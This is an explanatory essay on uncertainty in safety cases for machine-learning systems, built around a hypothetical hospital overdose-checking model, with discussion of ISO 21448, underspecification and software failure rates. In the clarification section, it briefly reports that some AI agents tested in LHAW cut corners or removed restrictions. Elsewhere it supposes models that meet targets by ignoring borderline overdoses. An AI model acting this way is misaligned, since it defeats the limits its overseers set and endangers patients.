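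On the common reading, someone who can name every outcome but has no odds for any of them faces Knightian uncertainty, even though they have left nothing out. Langlois and Cosgel's reading brings Knight much closer to ontological uncertainty. The closest match is a remark Knight makes almost in passing. After listing five ways in which people differ when they deal with uncertainty, he suggests adding a "sixth uncertainty factor" for events so unexpected that they hardly count as errors of judgement. "Knightian uncertainty" is therefore a poor label for a safety case, because the reader cannot tell which of these meanings the engineer intends.

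### One word with incompatible meanings

The term "ontological" is no safer. Zhang, Yue and He (2026), in *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation*, discuss software in which several language-model agents help cardiologists interpret heart scans. They call uncertainty ontological when it is inherent in the system or its surroundings and would remain even with complete information. They class aleatory uncertainty as a subtype. Their broader category includes random noise in an ultrasound image, changes in the software's structure while it runs, and the unpredictable ways a cardiologist and the software influence each other.

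Gansch and Adee's third planet is nearly the opposite case, because complete information would remove the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues use "epistemological" for some doubts that Gansch and Adee would treat as ontological, at least until someone thought of them. One example is whether a system trained on high-resolution scans of adults still works on scans of children from a handheld device.

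*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) uses "ontological" in Gansch and Adee's sense. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in a safety argument, and the taxonomy's "ontological defeaters" are risks that nobody has identified or anticipated. The term is slightly odd, because a risk has to be identified before it can be stated as a specific reason for doubt.

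| Source | Ordinary randomness | An omission that nobody has recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gansch and Adee | Aleatory | Ontological |
| Drouin and colleagues | Aleatory | Epistemic (completeness) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ontological (aleatory subtype) | Epistemological, by their definition |
| *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* | Aleatoric | Ontological |

A hospital and its supplier could agree that "ontological uncertainty remains" while one means random noise and the other means hazards nobody has found. The phrase "hazards we have not identified" is clearer.

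### Is it only epistemic uncertainty at its worst?

The main objection to a third category is that an unsuspected planet is something the physicist doesn't know. A telescope would supply the missing knowledge, so the uncertainty is epistemic by the usual definition, which doesn't require people to be aware of the knowledge they lack. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) explicitly counts lack of knowledge about a model's "domain of validity" as epistemic, and Drouin and colleagues classify even unknown omissions that way.

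Defenders of the category reply that error bars computed inside a model do not widen to account for what the model omits. William Fauriat argues this at length in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*. Fauriat discloses that Claude, Anthropic's language model, generated the article's prose. The article credits most of its theory to earlier literature and is best read as a recent statement of an old view. One of its illustrations is the philosophers' turkey, which is fed every morning and grows steadily more confident that it will be fed again. Its confidence peaks on the day before the holiday because its statistics, though sound, do not include the possibility of slaughter.

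The hospital could make the same mistake. Suppose pharmacists sometimes write "dose checked and approved" in a patient's record, and the note stays after the patient goes home. When the patient returns and a doctor enters a dangerous order, the model often treats the old approval as covering the new dose. Nobody on the safety team has thought of this, and the trial happens to use only patients with no earlier admissions. The model misses 30 of 5,000 dangerous orders, or 0.6%, and the team calculates a 95% range of about 0.4% to 0.9%.

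On the wards, 1 in 20 dangerous orders is for a patient with an old approval note, and the model misses half of those. The true pfd is

$$0.95\times0.006+0.05\times0.5=0.0307,$$

so at 2,000 dangerous orders a year the model misses about 61 instead of the expected 12. A larger trial of the same kind would only make the team more confident in the wrong figure. With 60 misses in 10,000 orders, the range narrows to about 0.5% to 0.8%, while the true figure is still 3.1%.

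The reply is correct about the trial, but Fauriat goes further and calls such omissions "structurally invisible" to formal analysis within the chosen frame. They may be invisible in advance, but after three months on the wards there would be about 15 misses where the team expected 3. If anyone was counting, an ordinary statistical check would show that something was wrong. The team could also widen its range to allow for unknown hazards, although the extra width would come from judgement, not the trial.

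Fauriat also argues that no procedure can certify an analysis as complete, because the procedure has its own finite list of things to check. Some lists are still better than others, as Fauriat accepts, and a hospital gains a great deal from a better one.

Whether to call unrecognised omissions "epistemic" is then largely a matter of taste. It matters more that they pass the three tests for a distinct kind of uncertainty. The team has overlooked a hazard, rather than being unsure of the rate of one it has already named. More trial orders of the same kind would not reveal the old notes, but asking how readmitted patients' records differ might. The 95% range from the trial makes no allowance for such omissions. Drouin and colleagues show that an organisation can keep the epistemic label and still handle them separately.

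Drouin and colleagues list safety margins among the defences against unknown omissions, but Fauriat objects that a safety factor of 1.5 on a beam's load protects only against the kinds of failure the engineer anticipated. Whether a margin helps seems to depend on how the unknown cause does its damage. A stronger beam will survive an unforeseen crowd as well as a foreseen one, because both act through weight, but it may not survive a fire. In the hospital, a pharmacist who independently checks every methotrexate order can catch a dangerous dose regardless of why the model missed it, but that protection weakens if the pharmacist reads "dose checked and approved" and believes it.

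### What happens when someone writes the hazard down

Suppose a nurse notices that several missed overdoses involved readmitted patients, and the team adds "old approval note" to its list of hazards. The team can now insert such notes into 1,000 test orders and measure how many the model misses. It is then left with ordinary epistemic uncertainty about a rate. The supplier might also remove old notes before the record reaches the model, which would have helped prevent missed overdoses even if nobody had known about the hazard.

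The list of hazards may still be incomplete after the team adds this one. The team may even have more reason to doubt that it is complete, because they now know that a remark elsewhere in the record can change the verdict on an order. Discharge letters and messages from relatives might have the same effect, and once someone mentions them, they too become hazards to test.

The team could instead include the unknown in the analysis without describing it. Gansch and Adee do this for a camera that classifies objects on the road. Its developers have planned for cars and pedestrians, so the analysis gives these probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 and assigns the remaining 0.1 to an "unknown" object. The hospital could add a line for "cause not on our list" and estimate its probability from incident records. If 4 of 40 missed orders in a year had no listed cause, the estimate would be 10%, and another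 year's records would improve it.

So even unknown events can have a rate, and uncertainty about that rate is epistemic. But the 10% doesn't show what to test or how badly the next surprise could hurt a patient, and the records contain only the misses that somebody noticed. In Gansch and Adee's example, further observation improves the estimate of how well the camera recognises cars and pedestrians, while handling unknown objects requires a more thorough study of the road environment and an extended model.

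The same hazard may also be unknown to one organisation and familiar to another. A different hospital may have told the supplier about old approval notes months earlier. Asking for the supplier's incident reports takes little effort and could add to the list hazards that no trial on the hospital's own wards would have revealed.

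## Specification uncertainty, or not knowing what the system should do

Specification uncertainty is doubt about what a system should do, or about whether its written requirements capture that. For example, the hospital's pfd is the share of dangerous orders that the model fails to flag, so nobody can calculate it without first deciding which orders are dangerous. According to a report published by ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, current AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour, which makes their hazards very difficult to analyse.

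### Incomplete, disputed and approximate requirements

People use "specification problem" to mean at least three different things. Suppose the hospital requires the model to flag any order that exceeds the drug's maximum dose for the patient's weight and kidney function.

This requirement is incomplete. A doctor might order paracetamol and also co-codamol, a painkiller that contains it. Each order is below its own maximum, but together they are an overdose. Once somebody points this out, everyone agrees the model should flag it, and one more sentence in the requirement fills the gap.

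People may also disagree about what the requirement should be. A patient dying of cancer needs a morphine dose well above the usual maximum. The palliative care doctor considers the dose right and does not want an alert to delay pain relief. The pharmacist wants to check every such order, because a tenfold typing error would look much the same on the screen. They disagree even though both know the drug well and neither has overlooked anything.

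Finally, the training data may only approximate the requirement. The supplier trains the model on past orders and labels an order dangerous if a pharmacist stopped it. The model therefore learns which orders pharmacists tended to stop, and these differ slightly from the dangerous ones because pharmacists stopped fewer orders on busy night shifts. This gap would remain even if the written requirement were complete and everyone agreed with it.

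Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, describe a real system with all three problems. "AI Clinician" advises doctors on treating sepsis in intensive care. It uses 48 variables to assign a patient to one of 750 states, then recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). It works only from the electronic record, so it may recommend more fluid when a doctor at the bedside could tell that the patient already has too much. Doctors disagree about how much to rely on fluids versus vasopressors. The intention is to treat and cure the patient, which the developers translated into choosing actions likely to move the patient to a higher-scoring state.

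### Specification and performance insufficiencies

Car makers have had to separate some of these problems. Their main standard for electronic systems, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions and assumes that the intended function is safe. But a car can also cause a crash when nothing in it has malfunctioned. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers that case, and its introduction mentions machine learning.

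ISO 21448 divides the causes of such hazards into two groups. An insufficiency of specification is a possibly incomplete specification that contributes to hazardous behaviour, and a performance insufficiency is a technical limitation that does the same. Either may stay hidden until a particular circumstance on the road, called a triggering condition, exposes it.

Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, illustrate both performance insufficiency and insufficiency of specification with an automated car following a truck that has sheets of ice on its roof. The car's sensors can observe the load only to a limited extent, so the car does not increase its distance, which is a performance insufficiency. Its developers have also specified an inadequate evasive manoeuvre for a falling load, which is an insufficiency of specification.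 Better sensors would help with the first problem but would not improve the manoeuvre.

In the hospital, the paracetamol gap is an insufficiency of specification. Missing an overdose because the doctor typed "mcg" without a space is a performance insufficiency, since the requirement covers that order. But the boundary depends on how the hospital writes its requirement. If the requirement were "flag every dangerous order", the missed paracetamol overdose would also be a performance insufficiency. A vague requirement can make a specification look complete while leaving the model or its supplier to interpret it.

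The standard's vocabulary has a related weakness. Putze and colleagues point out that it defines "intended functionality" as "specified functionality", which leaves no term for an intention that was never specified. They also find that it never defines "hazardous behaviour", although its definitions of both kinds of insufficiency depend on that term. They propose starting from harm and defining the other terms in sequence. *Risk Management Core* (2023) raises the more practical objection that ISO 21448 gives general guidelines for finding performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for finding specification insufficiencies.

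### The semantic gap

Burton and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what they specify. It arises when people's implicit and ambiguous intentions are more varied than the explicit specification. They trace it to a complex and unpredictable environment, a complex and unpredictable system, and the transfer of decisions from people to the system. When a hospital transfers part of a pharmacist's job to a model, for example, it has to write down things it never had to tell the pharmacist.

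Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, connect the semantic gap to insufficiencies of specification by writing the safety requirement as a contract:

$$\text{for every input } i:\quad A(i)\Rightarrow G(i,M(i)).$$

Here $M$ is the model, $A$ is the set of assumptions about its inputs and surroundings, and $G$ is what its output must guarantee. If an input meets the assumptions, the output must meet the guarantee. Since any realistic model makes some errors, Burton and Herd call a model acceptably safe if its outputs meet the guarantee with high enough probability over the inputs that meet the assumptions.

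Specification uncertainty is doubt about the assumptions $A$ and the guarantee $G$ themselves, rather than about how often $M$ satisfies $G$. The hospital may have left something out of its assumptions, or they may go out of date when a new ward opens. The team also has to turn the guarantee into something it can measure. For example, "flags dangerous orders" might become "flags 99.5% of the test orders that two pharmacists independently judged dangerous", which doesn't account for dangers that both pharmacists overlook.

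With machine learning, a developer can show a model examples of a task that nobody knows how to write down. Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the difficulty, because the developer must then demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches the intention, instead of deriving a suitable specification. Burton (2023), in a talk also titled *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, calls this the "specification paradox": if the behaviour was impossible to specify, it is unclear how anyone could define the conditions under which it is safe. Test data from the same source as the training data do not solve this. If the supplier takes both from the same night shifts, the model can score very well by repeating the pharmacists' omissions.

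The paradox is less severe than it sounds, because people can often recognise a bad answer without being able to write a rule for avoiding it. For example, two pharmacists can judge a thousand orders one by one. Their judgements give the hospital a usable partial specification, although it is little help with orders unlike those thousand.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Machine-learning researchers use "underspecification" in a different sense. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, which are examples set aside for testing from the same source as the training data. Similarly, the equation $x+y=10$ is underspecified because it has many equally valid solutions, such as 5 and 5 or 2 and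 8.

D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting values and other random steps in training. They then ran stress tests, which probe a model with specially chosen inputs. Some compare subgroups of the data, some use data that differ from the training data in a known way, and some change one detail of an input to see whether the output changes. Models with equivalent scores on held-out data behaved differently in the stress tests in every application studied, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patients' records.

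They distinguish this from a mismatch between the training data and the real task. In one case, a model for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink did predict cancer in the training data, so any model that did as well as possible on those data would use it. Two training runs would probably share that flaw. With underspecification, the runs have different flaws, and the held-out score cannot show which model is better.

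Suppose the supplier trains the medication model twice with different seeds, and both versions miss 6 in 1,000 dangerous orders on adult wards. On the children's ward, one misses 10 in 1,000 and the other 80. The two models would differ even if the requirement were clear. The hospital doesn't know how the particular model it bought behaves, so this is epistemic uncertainty, and testing that same model on children's orders would reduce it. If the supplier later retrains the model, the earlier result for children may not apply to the new version, even if the supplier reports an identical average score.

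The size of the effect is less clear for language models. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives an example in which a language model, fine-tuned with two different seeds, reaches 60% accuracy both times, but only 20% of the predictions overlap. This is the smallest overlap possible, because two models that are each right on 60% of the questions must both be right on at least 20% of them. The example shows how models with the same average accuracy can differ on individual questions, but it is unlikely to be typical. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty pre-training runs, found that performance on a range of tasks was largely stable across seeds. That is some reassurance, but D'Amour and colleagues are concerned about models that behave differently even when their average scores agree.

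Seed variation also affects comparisons between products. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that seed variation raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one medical-imaging model is better than another. If a hospital chooses between two suppliers based on a small difference in test scores, that difference may be due only to the random seeds used in training.

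The two senses of the word are connected in one respect. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for any required behaviour that the held-out score does not guarantee, which a team can do only if somebody has written down what is required. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) goes beyond testing, using clinicians' experience to constrain what the model learns in a study of prostate cancer.

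### What the user leaves out

Doctors can also leave out information when they use the system. Kirchhof and colleagues, whose proposal to study "underspecification" uncertainties came up earlier, distinguish two forms of it. In the first, the model does not know which task the user has in mind. If $x$ is the conversation so far, $t$ a possible task and $y$ the model's output, then

$$P(y\mid x)=\int P(y\mid t)\,P(t\mid x)\,dt.$$

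The model's output is an average over the tasks the user might mean. A doctor might paste a prescription for an overdose into a general-purpose assistant without any instruction. If there is a 70% chance that the doctor wants a dose check and a 30% chance that they want a translation, the assistant may warn about the dose only 70% of the time, even if it can do both tasks perfectly.

In the second form, the task is clear but a relevant fact is missing. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of asking when the first Harry Potter film came out, which depends on the country. They cite Min and colleagues, who found such ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries. The hospital's model has only one task, so it mostly faces this form, as with the methotrexate order that did not say how often to give the dose.

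Kirchhof and colleagues argue that giving a model more knowledge cannot remove this uncertainty, but that the model can be trained to ask. They accept that examples of past conversations may largely solve the problem where such conversations are standardised and plentiful, provided the model does not ask for things it has already been told.

AI agents still seem to find it difficult to ask for clarification at the right moment. *LHAW* (2026) tests agents on long tasks with missing information and concludes that current agents lack robust ways of recognising that something is missing. Some of the agents cut corners or removed restrictions. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) follows Kirchhof and colleagues in separating underspecification from gaps in a model's knowledge. It warns that agents tend to be overconfident, which makes their own uncertainty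 signals less reliable.

Missing facts are a more ordinary problem for the safety team than for the model. The team can count how often doctors leave out a relevant fact and test what the model does when they do. Missing facts then become part of the operational profile, and the model's response to them is measured as a miss rate like any other. The requirement may still need work, since somebody has to decide whether the model should ask the doctor, flag the order or pass it when such a fact is missing.

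### Meeting the intention and avoiding harm

Khlaaf objects to a different confusion, between safety and "value alignment", the aim of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values. Khlaaf classes alignment as a kind of system requirement, because system requirements describe what stakeholders want a system to do, and matching human values is one of the things they want. Safety means preventing harm, including harm caused by a system that does exactly what its stakeholders wanted. Khlaaf argues that developers who equate the two can neglect safety while believing they have dealt with it.

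*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) mentions a US recall of a driving automation system that its developers had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The cars were doing what the developers intended, but the regulator treated the behaviour as a safety defect. A hospital could make a similar mistake if it asked for fewer alerts and got a model that achieved this by ignoring borderline overdoses.

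One objection is that the hospital could include "do not contribute to harm" among its requirements. A harmful model would then fail to meet them, and the distinction between causing harm and failing to meet requirements would seem to disappear. Khlaaf answers that even well-intentioned specifications leave some hazards unexplored, so the developer still needs a separate risk assessment. This is convincing as practical advice, because a requirement to do no harm would not help anyone identify the co-codamol hazard.

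Khlaaf is less convincing in treating alignment, but not safety, as subjective. Koopman and Widen quote ISO 26262, which defines unreasonable risk as risk judged unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". By that definition, safety also depends on what people value. The two differ more in whom they consider, since alignment, in Khlaaf's account, starts from what stakeholders want, while safety starts from anyone who might be hurt.

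Khlaaf's distinction makes it harder to treat all misaligned behaviour as a specification problem. When the hospital asks for fewer alerts and gets them, the specification is at fault and rewriting it would help. But if the hospital asks for a warning about every dangerous order, and the model instead learns to flag the orders that night-shift pharmacists used to stop, the specification is already right. Rewriting it would change nothing unless the supplier also changed the training.

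Some people would still call the second case a specification problem, because they regard the training objective as the real specification. On this view, the supplier rewarded the wrong thing and the model did it. Under ISO 21448's terms, the label depends on whether "specification" means the hospital's document or the supplier's scoring rule. A safety case should state which meaning it uses, because the hospital can correct its document but probably has no access to the scoring rule. Under either meaning, a better objective may not be enough. D'Amour and colleagues found that training runs with the same objective and equal scores can produce models that behave differently.

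### Measuring or deciding

The dispute about morphine for dying patients is unlike the other cases, because no trial of the model could settle it. Suppose doctors enter 200 of these high-dose morphine orders a year, as well as 2,000 orders that everyone considers dangerous. The model misses 12 of the 2,000 and flags 20 of the 200. If the morphine orders do not count as dangerous, the pfd is 12 in 2,000, or 0.6%, and the 20 flags are false alarms. If they do count, the model misses 192 of 2,200, and the pfd is 8.7%.

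Both figures are correct for their definitions. The team could weight the definitions equally and report 4.7%, but that number would not describe the model under any policy the hospital might adopt. Further testing reduces doubt about a miss rate by bringing the estimate closer to a true value, but here there is no value to estimate until the hospital chooses what it wants.

Parts of the dispute are factual. Researchers can study how well a given dose relieves pain and whether it shortens life, and staff can ask patients what they want. If the doctor and the pharmacist disagree only because they expect different effects, evidence could settle the argument. But they might agree on every effect and still disagree about how much delay in pain relief is worth accepting to catch a rare typing error. Someone who believes that moral questions have correct answers would say that this, too, is uncertainty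 about a fact, but the safety team would still have no test to reveal the answer.

A supplier waiting for the hospital's ethics committee to decide is uncertain about what the committee will choose, and can assign probabilities to the possible decisions as it could for any other future event. The committee members cannot resolve their own doubt about what to choose by predicting how they will vote.

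A disputed requirement therefore passes the three tests for a distinct kind of uncertainty. First, the uncertainty is about what should count as a failure rather than how often failures happen. Second, people can reduce it by deciding what the requirement should be, but not by observing the model further. Third, it affects the calculation before any probability is estimated, because the requirement determines which outcomes to count. The other problems are less distinctive. An unnoticed omission from a requirement is close to ontological uncertainty. The difference between what the hospital asked for and what the model learned is epistemic, provided the hospital has said clearly what it wants.

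Who makes the decision also matters. Burton and Herd note that insufficiencies of specification can come from competing objectives and different views of how much residual risk is acceptable. According to Koopman and Widen, UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, leaves the creator of the safety case to define what "safe" means. That allows for sensible differences between products, but it also lets a company choose a definition under which its product passes. Since the decision about morphine can't be given a confidence interval, a regulator reading the hospital's case can instead ask who made the decision, whether palliative care doctors and patients had a say, and how the pfd would change under the definition that the hospital rejected.

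## Random and systematic failure in software

Once a hospital decides which missed orders count as failures, it must estimate how often they will happen. Safety standards handle this differently for hardware and software. Engineers give a relay a failure rate because it wears out at an unpredictable time. A program does not wear out, so the standards mostly require its developers to follow a careful process. Some engineers conclude that software has no failure rate, but others have argued for decades that it does.

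### Wear and design faults

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262 is its counterpart for cars. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Morgan, 2018), a message to a safety engineers' mailing list, discusses IEC 61508's definitions of the two kinds of failure. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from physical degradation. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures, documentation or something similar can eliminate it.

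Suppose the hospital's older, hand-coded dose checker sounds a buzzer in the pharmacy. The buzzer's contacts may corrode after two years or after twenty. The maker can estimate the rate from the records of many buzzers, and replacing the buzzer fixes the problem. But a wrong limit in the program's table, like the earlier one typed in milligrams, is in every copy of the program, so somebody has to correct the table because reinstalling the program does not help.

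Morgan finds the definitions puzzling. Stray radiation can flip a bit in a computer's memory, which is random but hardly degradation, so it seems to fall outside both definitions. Morgan also asks how documenting a systematic failure could eliminate it. The cause may be a mistake in a manual, in which case correcting the manual would eliminate the failure.

IEC 61508 gives each safety function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. For a function that acts on demand, level 2 means a pfd between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and each higher level is ten times stricter. The language model's pfd of 0.0059 would fall within level 2. Software inherits the level of the function it carries out. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) points out that the standard recommends development methods for that level but doesn't require anyone to show that the software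 is as reliable as the level implies.

The standard does recommend statistical testing for software, most strongly at level 4, according to Daniels and Tudor (2022) in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Its Annex D, which gives guidance rather than requirements, lists how many failure-free demands or hours each level needs. By contrast, DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software, warns that meeting one of its software levels does not give the software a failure rate. It offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

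### Littlewood's argument

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the terms "random" and "systematic" very misleading. They suggest that hardware needs probability while software can manage with purely deterministic arguments. Littlewood's case against this has four steps:

1. If a program has failed on a particular input, it will fail on that input every time until someone removes the fault.
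2. Nobody knows when an input that triggers the fault will next arrive, because that depends on the world outside the program.
3. Nobody therefore knows when the program will next fail.
4. Describing this uncertainty requires probability, just as it does for hardware.

"Systematic" describes the first step, how a fault causes a failure. The other steps concern when failures occur in use. The dose checker with the wrong limit in its table misses every dangerous order for that drug and catches all the others, so nothing in the program is random. If doctors enter 2,000 dangerous orders a year, and on average 3 of them are for this drug, the pfd is 3 in 2,000, or 0.0015. If these orders arrive independently of one another, the chance of at least one miss is about 22% in the next month and 95% in the next year. The same checker would have a pfd of zero at a hospital that never prescribes the drug.

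*Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (Tockey, 2015) reproduces a message in which Littlewood describes the uncertainty about when failures occur as aleatory. That fits the arrival of the orders, but the safety team also has epistemic uncertainty, because it does not know that the table has a fault or which drug the fault affects. A programmer who found the wrong entry could say exactly which orders the checker would miss, but not when a doctor would enter one.

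The first step, that software is deterministic, has exceptions in practice. Littlewood notes that software failures are often difficult to reproduce because they depend on conditions that are hard to observe, such as what other programs on the same computer are doing. These exceptions do not weaken the argument, because it justifies using probability even if software is deterministic, which is the strongest point against doing so. If the program sometimes behaves differently on the same input, that is another reason to use probability.

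The fourth step is easier to dispute. Littlewood asserts in the message that probability is the only candidate for calculating with uncertainty, but some analysts prefer worst-case bounds. Anyone who uses a bound because they don't know when the next failure will occur has still accepted the third step.

### Is the chance of failure constant?

Daniels and Tudor criticise the statistics that engineers build on this argument. Many reliability models treat repeated runs of a program as a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials that each end in success or failure, with the same chance of failure every time. Daniels and Tudor accept that each run either succeeds or fails, but they deny that the chance of failure is usually the same on every run.

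In one of their examples, a program adds 1 to a 16-bit counter each time it runs. The counter can hold at most 65,535, so the first 65,535 runs succeed. On the next run, the counter returns to zero and the program is certain to give a wrong output. An engineer who had watched all those successes would be very confident in the program just before it failed.

By the usual formula, the engineer's 65,535 successes in a row justify 99% confidence that the program fails less than about once in 14,000 runs. If the counter restarts after each failure, the program fails once in 65,536 runs, so the claim is true of the long-run average but badly misleading about the next run, which will fail. The claim would also mislead a hospital with ten copies of the program that all started on the same day and run equally often, because all ten would fail together.

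Their second example is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and fails the next day. The main problem is the choice of test period, because four years without a leap day do not represent the dates on which people will use the program, just as a trial on adult wards does not represent a children's ward.

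Running a million copies of a program for an hour each gives a million hours of experience, but Daniels and Tudor object that this gives no confidence that one copy will run for two hours. For instance, a program that slowly fills its memory might run for an hour but fail before the second hour is up.

All these examples are evidence against a constant failure rate, but none of them shows that the time of failure is certain unless somebody already knows about the fault. An engineer who inspects the counter can predict exactly which run will fail, but would presumably repair the program instead of calculating its reliability.

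Ladkin and Littlewood had conceded much of this seven years earlier. They treat a constant failure rate as a condition that engineers must show to hold for a particular program, and they warn that developers who just "put in the numbers" from operating records will generally go wrong. Their conditions include the following:

- The output depends only on the current input, or the program returns to a known starting state before each demand.
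- The inputs in future use have the same distribution as those in the records.
- Somebody detects and records every failure.
- No unnoticed feature of the surroundings affects the result.

A program can meet the first condition even if it stores earlier readings. A program that detects a rapid rise in temperature has to store them, but Ladkin and Littlewood treat the whole sequence of readings as one input. Some nuclear protection systems also meet the condition, because they reset after each demand. The counter fails it because its value carries over from one run to the next.

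The last condition can be hard to check. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a case in which a developer assured the assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

On the second condition, Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions must be identical, not just similar. They imagine software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a special combination of inputs. That combination never appears in the operating records. If it occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will fail there, even though the inputs look almost the same as before.

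Taken literally, the requirement would rule out nearly every real program, and it seems stricter than necessary. If new inputs make up at most 1 in 10,000 demands, and each demand starts afresh, they can add at most 1 in 10,000 to the pfd, even if the program fails on all of them. But it is hard to know that the share is so small. The engineer has to justify that figure with more than the records, because in the case of the maintenance mode, anyone relying on the records alone would put the share at zero.

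The two sides are closer than the title of Daniels and Tudor's article suggests. Daniels and Tudor accept that a constant rate may be a fair assumption for a simple interlock (a device that blocks an unsafe action) whose software keeps no memory of earlier runs. Littlewood writes that "there is no advocacy here" for treating every system this way. Tockey finds three positions in the mailing-list argument. Some engineers think reliability is irrelevant because software is deterministic. Others would infer reliability from tests that fairly represent use. A third group doubts that anyone can know whether the tests do so. Littlewood's argument answers the first group but does not resolve the third group's doubt.

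### Failure rates and design causes

Khlaaf's objection would remain even if the rate were constant. Khlaaf argues that measuring software as if it failed randomly is technically infeasible and does not help to uncover the design problems behind systematic failures. A typical example is a race condition, in which two parts of a program use the same data at the wrong moment. Bertrand Ricque, an engineer in the discussion that Tockey joined, similarly complained that a probability for a whole system combines wrong code, wrong specifications and hardware problems into one number.

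Khlaaf is right that a failure rate does not identify a cause. A trial in which the model misses 12 of 2,000 dangerous orders gives the hospital a figure for its residual risk, but someone has to study the 12 orders to find out what the supplier should change. Testing does supply those orders, although it tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures and miss the rest. Littlewood cites a study of large IBM systems by Adams, in which about a third of the faults were triggered so rarely that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Reading the design may be the only practical way to find such a fault.

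Design evidence has the opposite weakness. Littlewood accepts that good practice is necessary for very reliable software, but finds no evidence that it is sufficient. Even a long record for one development method would give only the average reliability of the software it produced, and the next product might be worse. So a hospital cannot use a certificate that the developers followed their process to work out how many overdoses will reach the ward.

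Whether measurement is feasible depends on the target. For aircraft flight controls, where the requirement may be one failure in a billion hours, both sides agree that no practical amount of testing before service would be enough. Other targets are far less demanding. At Sizewell B, an English nuclear power station, experts combined test results with evidence from the development process and from analysis of the code. They agreed that the evidence for the main protection software did not support the pfd of 1 in 10,000 originally required, but did support 1 in 1,000. A reassessment of the plant's wider safety case showed that 1 in 1,000 was sufficient. The figure rested partly on judgement, because the tests were not statistically representative of real demands, but it was still included in the safety case as a number.

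Daniels and Tudor reply with the record of aviation, which has relied on process requirements instead of failure rates. After nearly 30 years, with about 27,000 commercial jets in service, no aircraft had been lost on a passenger flight because software developed to DO-178C or its predecessor, DO-178B, failed to implement its requirements correctly. This record is impressive, but it is itself statistical evidence from experience in use, and it was not available when the first of those aircraft entered service.

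The record also leaves out accidents in which the software met its requirements. On the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, the flight-control software correctly implemented requirements that made it push the nose down after a sensor failed. Daniels and Tudor conclude that engineers should concentrate on better requirements and on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software. Tudor's company, D-RisQ, develops such a tool. Littlewood had cautioned that a proof is of limited use when the formal specification does not capture what the engineers need.

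### The same dispute over machine learning

Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, engineers mainly from French industry and research institutes, argue in the white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) that learned software has both random and systematic errors. They note that ISO 26262 considers both kinds for hardware but only systematic ones for software. In their view, machine learning is stochastic by nature and also takes in the measurement errors in its data. They conclude that current software standards do not apply to machine learning and that it needs new ones.

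But their "random error" differs from random failure in the safety standards. They begin with measurement, where random error is the scatter between repeated readings and systematic error shifts every reading the same way. They then match these to variance and bias in machine learning. Variance is error from a model's sensitivity to small changes in its training data, and bias is error from mistaken assumptions in the learning method.

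If the supplier had trained the medication model on a slightly different set of past orders, the model would miss somewhat different overdoses. This variation is called variance. The hospital, however, buys one trained model. Its misses do not come from corrosion or wear, and a second copy would have the same weaknesses, so they are systematic failures by the definition in IEC 61508, even though chance played a part in training. Delseny and colleagues consider only models that finish learning before use, which strengthens the case for calling these failures systematic. New standards for such models may be justified, but not on the grounds that "random" needs a second meaning.

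Khlaaf reaches a similar conclusion about hardware techniques from the opposite starting point. Khlaaf argues that machine-learning models fail systematically, and that their size and seemingly non-deterministic behaviour make hardware methods even less suitable for them than for ordinary software. Khlaaf mainly criticises failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list how each component can fail and what would follow. That method suits a buzzer much better than a neural network, whose individual numbers have no separate functions that could fail. The objection is weaker against counting how often the whole model misses an order.

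Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, defend counting the systematic failures of learned components. They agree that the failures are systematic, because the same input in the same state always produces the same output. (This does not hold for a language model that samples its words, unless the random draws count as part of its state.) But they argue that the safety function as a whole already has a numerical target, and systematic faults contribute to its failures whether or not anyone counts them. Some faults in learned components will probably remain after all reasonable efforts to remove them, and engineers have methods for estimating how often these will cause failures in use.

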